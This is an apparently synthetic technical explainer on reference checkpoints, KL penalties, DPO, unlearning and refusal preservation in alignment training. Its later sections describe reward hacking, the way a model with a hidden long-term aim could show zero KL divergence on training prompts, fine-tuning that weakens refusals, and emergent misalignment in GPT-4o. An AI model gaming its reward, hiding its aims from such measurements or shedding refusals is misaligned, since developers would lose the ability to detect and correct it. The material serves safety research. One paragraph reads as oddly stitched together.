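# Reference checkpoints in alignment training: when to pull a model toward an earlier version and when to push it away

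## Reference checkpoints, distance and reversion

A reference checkpoint is a saved earlier copy of a language model that developers compare with the model as they train it further, usually to guide that training. Many methods add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the saved copy, so that it can learn something new without losing what it had already learned. A smaller group of methods rewards distance, usually because the saved copy has some knowledge or behaviour that the developers want to remove. Alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, uses both. The choice depends on what the saved copy was like and on whether a model that stays close to it tends to revert to it.

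### Training stages and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one moment. Anyone with a checkpoint can run the model as it was then or resume training from that point.

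Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the checkpoint the previous one left. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's technical report on six open models, reports that the largest model learned to predict the next token during pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. A model at this point has learned a great deal, but it mostly continues text and does not yet reliably answer questions as an assistant would.

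Post-training changes that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a second model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The order of these stages varies. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* with SFT, then DPO, then RL, but they also trained a variant by applying RL directly to the pretrained model. The K2 Team trained five specialists with RL, merged their weights into one model and only then did the SFT.

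Post-training is short compared with the training before it. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The gap in data is often wider. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes post-training datasets as frequently orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. One explanation for why safety training is fragile is based on this imbalance.

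Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down requests for help with serious harm, usually happens during post-training, but it is rarely the last change to the weights. Many companies let customers fine-tune a finished model on their own data. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that this fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful.

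Studying any of this requires intermediate checkpoints, but many developers publish only the final one. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints across its six models, and the Olmo team released checkpoints from every stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared the first and last versions of six base models, but could follow the change stage by stage only for the three whose developers had published the checkpoints in between. If a company withholds the earlier checkpoints, outsiders cannot measure how far its model has moved since before refusal training.

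### Two kinds of reference

Two checkpoints matter most. The *pre-intervention checkpoint* is the model just before a safety-relevant change, such as refusal training or the removal of dangerous knowledge. The *aligned checkpoint* is the model just after safety training, before anyone fine-tunes it further.

The same formula for penalizing movement away from a reference checkpoint can protect or weaken a model's refusals, depending on which checkpoint is the reference. Suppose that before refusal training a model complies with a request for a working nerve agent recipe 99 times in 100, and afterwards it refuses almost every time. If developers apply the penalty during refusal training and use the checkpoint from before that training as the reference, the penalty pushes the model to keep complying, which opposes the training. If a customer later fine-tunes the finished model on tax questions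 with the aligned checkpoint as the reference, the penalty pushes the model to keep refusing.

Whether a checkpoint is a good reference depends on the prompt. The checkpoint from before safety training answers ordinary questions well, and heavy refusal training can make the model refuse them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, therefore pull the model towards that checkpoint on harmless prompts only. They reason that this limits needless refusals while leaving the model free to change on harmful requests.

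The labels also depend on which change is being made. A model that refuses well is the aligned checkpoint for refusals. If its developers then want to remove its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the same model becomes the pre-intervention checkpoint for that change. A method that pushes the weights away from it could damage the refusals along with the knowledge.

Researchers have written much more about how to keep a model close to a reference than about which reference to choose. Cha and Cho (2025) make this complaint in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, noting that training from human feedback almost always uses the initial SFT model. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on such training, also gives the instruction-tuned model as the usual choice, with an earlier RL checkpoint as an alternative. If the RL stage is supposed to teach refusals, among other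 things, then the usual reference is a pre-intervention checkpoint.

### Imposed and spontaneous attraction

An attractor is a checkpoint or solution towards which training moves the model. The attraction can arise in two quite different ways.

*Imposed* attraction comes from a term that developers write into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They choose the reference, they set the strength, and they can delete the term. *Spontaneous* attraction needs no such term. Nothing in the later training refers to the old checkpoint, and the model's behaviour heads back towards it anyway. (A repeller, by contrast, is a checkpoint from which a loss term or a direct edit of the weights drives the model away.)

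In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models generally show spontaneous attraction, which they call elasticity, meaning that further fine-tuning after alignment tends to return a model to the behaviour it formed in pretraining. In their formal definition, a model $p_0$ is aligned on a dataset $D_a$ to get $p_1$, which is then trained on a much smaller dataset $D_b$. If the result lies within a small chosen distance of $p_0$, they call the last step *inverse alignment*. The size condition matters most, since it requires that undoing the alignment take far less data than the alignment did.

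However, the definition places no limit on what $D_b$ contains, so it covers examples chosen to reverse the alignment as well as a customer's tax questions. If a deliberate attack can reverse the alignment with little training, that is a real weakness, but it is weaker evidence of a spontaneous pull than reversal under ordinary training. Ordinary training does not always cause reversal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports one run of harmless capability fine-tuning, over a substantial number of tokens, in which the model did not return to the level of alignment it had at the end of pretraining. Spontaneous attraction therefore seems best demonstrated case by case.

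### Reversion and the relearning test

Reversion is the return of behaviour or knowledge that an intervention had removed, after further training that wasn't meant to teach it again. For example, a model has reverted if a customer fine-tunes it on tax questions and it becomes willing to explain nerve agents again. If the customer instead fine-tunes it on a hundred nerve agent recipes, the model may have recovered something old or learned something new, and its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

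The ambiguity is worst in *unlearning*, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers commonly check the result with a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how fast the knowledge comes back. A quick return suggests that the method hid the knowledge but left it in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, identify two problems with this reasoning. Without a reliable baseline for a model that really lacks the facts, researchers can't tell whether a recovery in accuracy after, say, fifty training steps is fast. And if the fine-tuning data contain the tested facts, the model learns them from that data.

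Their solution uses facts that can't be inferred from one another. One of their datasets lists major events of the twentieth century with their years. They split it into five parts, apply unlearning to all five, retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. The four parts shouldn't help the model work out the years in the fifth, so if it answers those questions correctly again, the information must have still been in its weights. For the methods they tried on knowledge from pretraining, most of the lost accuracy returned. This is about as clean a separation of reversion from new learning as the field has, but it works only for knowledge that comes in independent pieces, and refusal is harder to divide that way.

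A model's behaviour can also revert without its weights returning to where they were. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models in one direction and then back until their behaviour scores matched those of the starting model. These models still gave the data from the first round of training a higher probability than the starting model did, and the difference was generally larger when the first round was deeper.

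### Measuring distance

A model can be close to the reference in its outputs, its internal activations or its weights. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls similarity of outputs functional and similarity of activations representational. Neither term covers similarity of weights.

For outputs, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options, it is

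$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It takes the log-ratio of the two probabilities for each option and averages these using the probabilities in $P$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the distributions match. Suppose three tokens could come next, and the model in training gives them probabilities $P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ where the reference gives $Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Then

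$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.236-0.081-0.069\approx 0.085,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}\approx -0.168+0.122+0.139\approx 0.092.$$

KL divergence usually has different values in the two directions, which is one reason it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The gap is small here, but it widens when one distribution puts very little probability on an outcome that is likely under the other, as happens in refusal training. The reference in the nerve agent example complies with the request 99% of the time. If the new model refuses half the time partway through refusal training, the divergence is about 1.61 nats with the new model first and about 0.64 with the reference first. The first figure is larger because refusals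 make up half of its average, and each is fifty times more likely under the new model than under the reference. The KL penalty in training from human feedback normally puts the model in training first.

Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so developers sample answers from the model in training and average the difference between the log-probabilities that it and the reference checkpoint assign to them. The result depends on which prompts they use. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a case where this matters for safety. The penalty covered only prompts in the training context, so its small logged values did not limit how much the rate of unsafe answers could change in plain chat.

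Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute between input and output. To compare two models' activations, researchers run both models on the same text and measure how much the activations differ. This can reveal differences that don't appear in the final answers, but only for the text the researchers chose.

Distance in weights needs no text at all. The usual choice is the L2, or Euclidean, distance:

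$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2},$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ list the weights of the two models. If a toy model's three weights go from $(0.4, -1.0, 2.0)$ to $(0.7, -1.0, 1.6)$, the distance is $\sqrt{0.09+0+0.16}=0.5$. It is cheap and unambiguous, and it ignores what the weights do. Swap two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, and the network computes exactly the same function, yet the L2 distance can be large.

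Fisher information helps connect distance between weights to KL divergence between outputs. It measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change in a single weight or along a direction in weight space. When Fisher information is low in some direction, the weights can move far in that direction with almost no increase in KL divergence, but when it is high, even a small change alters the model's answers. Two checkpoints can therefore be close by one measure and far apart by the other.

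The choice of measure affects results. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared measures of all three kinds as predictors of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns a new task. KL divergence from the original model predicted forgetting much better than any distance in weights. Staying close to the original model was good in this case because that model had abilities worth keeping.

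### The open question

A reference checkpoint may have behaviors that training should remove. If staying close to it helps preserve a model's skill at mathematics, it might equally preserve the model's tendency to explain nerve agents. Does closeness to the pre-intervention checkpoint predict reversion? If so, should training push the model away from it?

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) responds to a recent proposal that unlearning lasts better when the model ends up farther, in L2 distance, from the original. The paper objects that adding random noise also moves the weights far from the original. The resulting model may even pass a relearning test, because it no longer does anything well.

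## The KL penalty in training from human feedback

Developers most often pull a model towards a reference checkpoint when they train it from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its predictions provide the scores for RL. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the checkpoint where RL began. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this penalty to work on optimal control in the 2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019.

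### The objective and its optimum

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the reference checkpoint's probability for the same answer, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

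The positive number $\beta$ is a price: it sets how much reward the model must gain to justify each nat of divergence. (Reversing the sign of the penalty would make the reference a repeller, which is roughly how some unlearning losses work.)

A few lines of algebra give the best possible model under this objective. Leave out $x$ and write both terms as a single average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

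The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Terminal-RSI* (2026) gives the same identity. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second term is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

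Suppose the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At $\beta=1$ the second answer's weight is multiplied by $e$, rising from 0.1 to about 0.272, and its probability becomes $0.272/(0.9+0.272)\approx0.23$. At $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the probability exceeds 0.999. Developers tend to use small values of $\beta$. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as typical of RL with automatically checked answers and treats $\beta=1$ as a stress test. At 0.04 the multiplier is about 72 billion, so, at least if training reaches the optimum, a clear difference in reward easily outweighs the reference's preference.

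By the same arithmetic, the penalty leaves some compliance in place even when refusal training works perfectly. In this example, the reference is the model from before refusal training, which complies with the nerve agent request 99% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The optimal model still complies about 97% of the time at $\beta=1$ and about 0.45% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

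*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that the optimum with a KL penalty preserves the reference's relative probabilities among answers with the same reward. If the reward model scores a curt refusal and a considerate one equally, the optimal model produces them in the same ratio as the reference does.

An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, because zero times any multiplier is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that giving it any probability would also make the KL divergence infinite. Language models almost never assign an answer exactly zero probability, so the practical limit comes from sampling. If an answer's probability is $10^{-30}$, the model won't write it during training, so RL can't reward it.

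Choosing $\beta$ in advance is difficult because nobody knows how much divergence a given value will produce. Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust $\beta$. According to Lambert, the controller raised $\beta$ when the model had moved too far and lowered it when the model had moved too little, by at most 2% per update. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed value or dropped the KL penalty.

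### Direct preference optimization

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the model in training, but it keeps the reference. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, began with the optimum above and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that someone prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that needs only the preference data and two sets of probabilities:

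$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

At the start of training the two models match, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.693$. If $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.626.

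The loss falls by exactly as much if the preferred answer drops to half its old probability and the other to an eighth, because it depends only on the gap between the two ratios. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note that both probabilities usually decrease during DPO. Some of the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset. In RL, the model would sample some of those answers and be penalized for them. DPO therefore holds a model to its reference less firmly than the shared formula suggests.

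### Over-optimizing the reward

The penalty is mainly meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. If the reward model slightly overrates long or confident answers, training without the penalty will produce more and more of them. The reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimization or reward hacking. The reward model learned from answers much like the reference checkpoint's, so its scores are presumably most reliable near that checkpoint.

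*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested how well the penalty does this job. The researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained the language model against an imperfect proxy, so they could see both scores. When they varied the penalty for a model with 1.2 billion weights, the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting model stayed about the same. A stronger penalty only made the model settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers set the penalty to zero in their other RL experiments.

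This result fits poorly with the usual account. The penalty limited how far the model moved but did not improve the movement it allowed. A developer could have had the same protection by monitoring the divergence and stopping training at a chosen value. The paper warns that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Its RL algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also restrains each update relative to a recent copy of the model. That restraint also slowed the drift from the starting point, and it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

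### What closeness does not prevent

The derivation of the optimum assumed that $Z$ is finite. It can be infinite if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. The objective then has no maximum, and a model can reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference.

Suppose ordinary answers score about 10, but one nonsensical answer scores 10,000 by mistake. The reference model writes that answer once in a billion answers. A model that writes it once in a thousand doubles its average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.013 nats, which would look excellent on a training chart. The other 999 answers are no better, so users gain nothing from the extra reward.

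The simplest reply is to bound the reward. If an automatic check returns only 0 or 1, then $Z$ cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, and developers can clip a reward model's scores to similar effect. RL also can't reinforce the nonsense answer until the model samples it. A run that samples a million answers from a model close to the reference has about a one in a thousand chance of producing it. This protection is weaker if the error covers many similar answers, some of which the reference produces fairly often.

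Another weakness, unrelated to extreme scores, is that the reference itself may give some probability to bad plans. Always choosing a plan that the reference follows with probability $q$ adds $\ln(1/q)$ nats to the KL divergence. For a plan with a probability of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats, or a penalty of about 1.4 units of reward at $\beta=0.1$. If the reward model overrates the plan by more than that, the optimal model will usually follow it. Human writing contains plenty of fraud, flattery and sabotage, so a model trained on it is unlikely to give such plans zero probability.

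A defender of the penalty can answer that it still rules out most of the strange plans an unconstrained optimiser might find, since a plan needs both a high reward and some probability under the reference model. I think that is true, but it is only a partial defence.

 It depends on the reference, though, and developers can improve the odds by choosing one that has already had some safety training.

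Another objection is that the penalty acts on wording, so a model can still write natural prose that leads step by step to cheating on its task. The arithmetic gives this some support, because the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. If a plan depends on a single word that the reference would choose 1% of the time, always choosing that word adds 4.6 nats to the penalty. A slight, harmless change of style that adds 0.01 nats per token is penalized more, since it adds 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

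*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers can converge on one popular answer, right or wrong, while incurring little KL penalty. If the model changes only its final answer, the penalty applies to just a few tokens, whereas changing the reasoning incurs it throughout.

However, closeness in wording does put some limit on plans. If the reference carries out a plan in a fraction $q$ of its responses and the trained model does so in a fraction $p$, then

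$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This holds however the plan is worded. If $q$ is one in a million, a divergence of one nat caps $p$ at about 9.5%. This limit is loose, since the plan could still become almost a hundred thousand times more common. The inequality also covers only behavior that appears in the responses. If a model with a harmful long-term aim answers every training prompt just as the reference would, its KL divergence on those prompts is zero.

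### Faulty estimates of the divergence

All of this assumes that training applies the penalty in the formula, and often it doesn't. Developers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, usually with one of two formulas. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, they are

$$K_1=-\ln\rho,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\ln\rho.$$

Both estimators give the correct KL divergence on average when the samples come from the model being trained. $K_3$ is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

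Training follows the gradient, however, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the log-ratios and the answers the model is likely to write. Automatic differentiation misses the second effect if developers put the estimate directly into the loss. They can instead subtract the estimate from the reward, so that RL treats it as part of the score. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations of estimator and placement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems.

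| Estimator | Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | Zero on average | Sometimes unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| $K_3$ | Loss | Biased | Stable |

With $K_1$ in the loss, the penalty does not pull the model towards the reference and only adds noise. The correct version gave better results than the biased ones on mathematics and other tasks.

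The last row matters most because it describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. When $K_3$ is used in the loss, its average gradient for a single token is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This divergence has the opposite direction to the one in the objective, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for a token that the reference often produces approaches zero.

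The difference could matter for refusal training. For the earlier reference that complies 99% of the time, with $\beta=0.1$ and each answer treated as a single token, the intended penalty leaves compliance at about 0.4%, while the reversed one leaves it at about 10%. A developer who used a pre-intervention checkpoint as the reference could retain over twenty times as much of the unwanted behaviour because of an implementation detail.

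The company DeepSeek met a related problem in practice. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), explains that $K_3$ gives huge weights to tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference, and that the resulting noise can destabilise training. DeepSeek corrects for this by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the current model's probability for the token to that of the slightly older copy that wrote it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead computes the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples only the rest.

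### References that move

The reference can change during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues update it during DPO, in a method they call Trust Region DPO. A *soft update* moves the reference's weights a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the current model's weights at every step. A *hard update* replaces the reference with the current model every $\tau$ steps.

They argue that as ordinary DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, the loss flattens, which makes it hard to reverse an early fall in the probability of the preferred answers. Resetting the reference brings the gap back to zero and restores the slope. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones.

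Updating the reference too fast can also hurt performance, because a reference that follows the model closely does little to restrain it. On a summarisation task, a smaller model with $\alpha=0.6$ beat ordinary DPO in 46.6% of comparisons and lost in 41.2%. At $\alpha=0.8$, it won 19.0% and lost 75.4%.

Long RL runs use resets for a different reason, to recover when training becomes unstable or stalls. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes runs in which scores on a programming benchmark suddenly dropped, or in which progress stopped while the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the model, cleared the optimizer's stored state and continued training. This restored stability, but it is hard to say how much the new reference contributed because they made both changes at once.

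Resetting has a simple effect in theory. If each round reaches its optimum and the next round uses that optimum as its reference, the exponential factors multiply. After $m$ rounds,

$$\pi_m(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that training for $m$ rounds and resetting the reference after each one is equivalent to a single optimization against the first reference with a weaker penalty, $\beta/m$. Ten rounds at $\beta=1$ would raise the probability of the second answer in the earlier example from 0.1 to above 0.999, just as a single round at $\beta=0.1$ does. An answer with zero probability under the first reference stays at zero however many times the developers reset.

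He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep both the old reference and a new one. Standard PPO already restrains the model in two ways, with a KL penalty towards the initial model $\pi_0$ and a limit on each step away from the current model $\pi_t$. As these two models drift apart, fewer and fewer options satisfy both restraints. He and colleagues replace them with a weighted sum of two KL penalties and prove that it is equivalent to a single penalty towards

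$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

If the initial model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the current model gives them 0.5 each, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the combined reference gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

On a helpfulness task with a thousand test prompts, another language model judged the answers. Standard PPO's answers beat those of the initial model 80.9% of the time, and the two-penalty version's answers beat them 88.4% of the time. Adding PPO's usual step limit back to the two-penalty version raised its win rate to 90.4%.

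But in the ideal case, the new method also reduces to a weaker penalty. Repeating the update until it stops changing gives the same optimum as a single penalty of $\alpha\beta$ towards the initial model, so the gains must come from the weaker penalty or from a better path through imperfect training. Either could help when the initial model is a pre-intervention checkpoint with behaviors worth removing. If the initial model is the one with good refusals, moving the reference removes the protection gradually, because any refusals lost before an update are also missing from the new reference.

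### Reasoning training without a reference

Developers have increasingly weakened or dropped the penalty when training models to reason and use tools. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps it but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, an open model released in 2026, removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". He also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

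Limited memory can also rule out the penalty, which requires a second model to supply the reference probabilities. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained on two GPUs that could not hold both models.

The main reason for the change is that the reward comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs software tests. Such a program has fewer errors to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the model where the reward is reliable, but it can still have some. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to inspect the checks in their own dataset of computer tasks, and it flagged 76.4% of the checks as too weak to enforce a correct solution. They rewrote the faulty checks before the final training.

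Tool use has also changed which kind of drift developers worry about. An agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and the copy of the model that generates those turns often differs slightly from the copy being trained. Lambert, a co-author of *Tmax*, says drift between these copies is the more pressing cause of failed runs. Ivison and colleagues therefore ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. DeepSeek similarly excludes some low-scoring answers that the current model has become much less likely to write. Both methods compare the model with a very recent copy of itself, so neither specifically preserves anything from the original checkpoint.

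Without the penalty, training can collapse sooner or more severely. According to Lambert, the *Tmax* team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and left it out. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found the same trade-off in mathematics training, where a penalty with $\beta=0.04$ delayed collapse but substantially reduced accuracy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term in small models trained from scratch with rare rewards, but that term compared the model with a recent copy of itself.

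The evidence on whether the penalty preserves older abilities is just as mixed. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with and without a penalty, averaging scores over two domains. The usual penalty raised the average from 39.0 to 47.8 in one setting but lowered it from 52.6 to 30.5 in another. Reversing the KL divergence, so that the reference comes first, improved the average in both settings.

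None of these comparisons measured refusals. A reasoning run without a KL penalty has no explicit term to preserve the starting checkpoint's refusals, and whether the model keeps them depends on the training data and on how far it moves from that checkpoint.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close anyway

RL often moves a model surprisingly little, even with no KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with SFT by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with no KL term and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method so that the results wouldn't depend on one lucky setting, then compared the best trade-offs between learning new skills and keeping old ones.

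RL improved the new skill and left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, but SFT lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

The explanation is that SFT uses answers supplied by someone else, which may be very unlike anything the model would write, while RL is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written itself. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If it keeps only the correct samples and learns their proportions, the probabilities of the two correct answers become 0.75 and 0.25. The new model's divergence from the original is then about 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. A model that learns to give only the rarer correct answer, because the supervised dataset contains no other, is just as accurate but has a divergence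 of 2.3 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a success-or-failure reward reaches this closest solution under idealised conditions. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the penalised optimum approaches the same solution. On-policy training can therefore pull a model toward its starting checkpoint even when the loss contains no term that does so.

They then tested whether this closeness explains the difference in forgetting. Training language models many times is expensive, so they used a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different solutions were equally accurate. A curve based only on KL divergence, measured on the new task with the original model first, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$). The reverse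 direction accounted for 93%, the best measure of change in the weights for 58%, and the best measure of change in the activations for 55%. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

Two further experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation would. In the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the network least and trained on those with ordinary SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with RL. On the science questions, they compared four training methods and found that the results depended mainly on whether the model learned from its own answers. Penalising wrong answers as well made little difference.

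The relationship may not hold for the largest models, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not test. They also measured the loss of useful abilities, such as general knowledge and programming, whereas refusal training aims to make the model forget its old compliance. If on-policy training moves a model as little as the reward allows, it could leave much of the pre-intervention checkpoint's behavior intact.

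RL's changes to a model are concentrated at a small share of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL, using their next-token probabilities at every position in the same competition mathematics solutions. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in a version trained without a KL penalty, and at over 98% in the other, which had tighter restraints. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

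The team then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small fraction of the RL-trained model's tokens into the original model's solutions gradually recovered the gain in accuracy. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to the original level. A few tokens at the right points determined whether the solutions were correct, so a model can stay close to its reference at almost every token and still behave very differently.

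## Holding a fine-tuned model close to its aligned version

A company that fine-tunes its model on a customer's data usually runs the training itself, so it can add a penalty that keeps the model close to the aligned checkpoint.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the research on this defence concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, asserting for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these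 questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50%.

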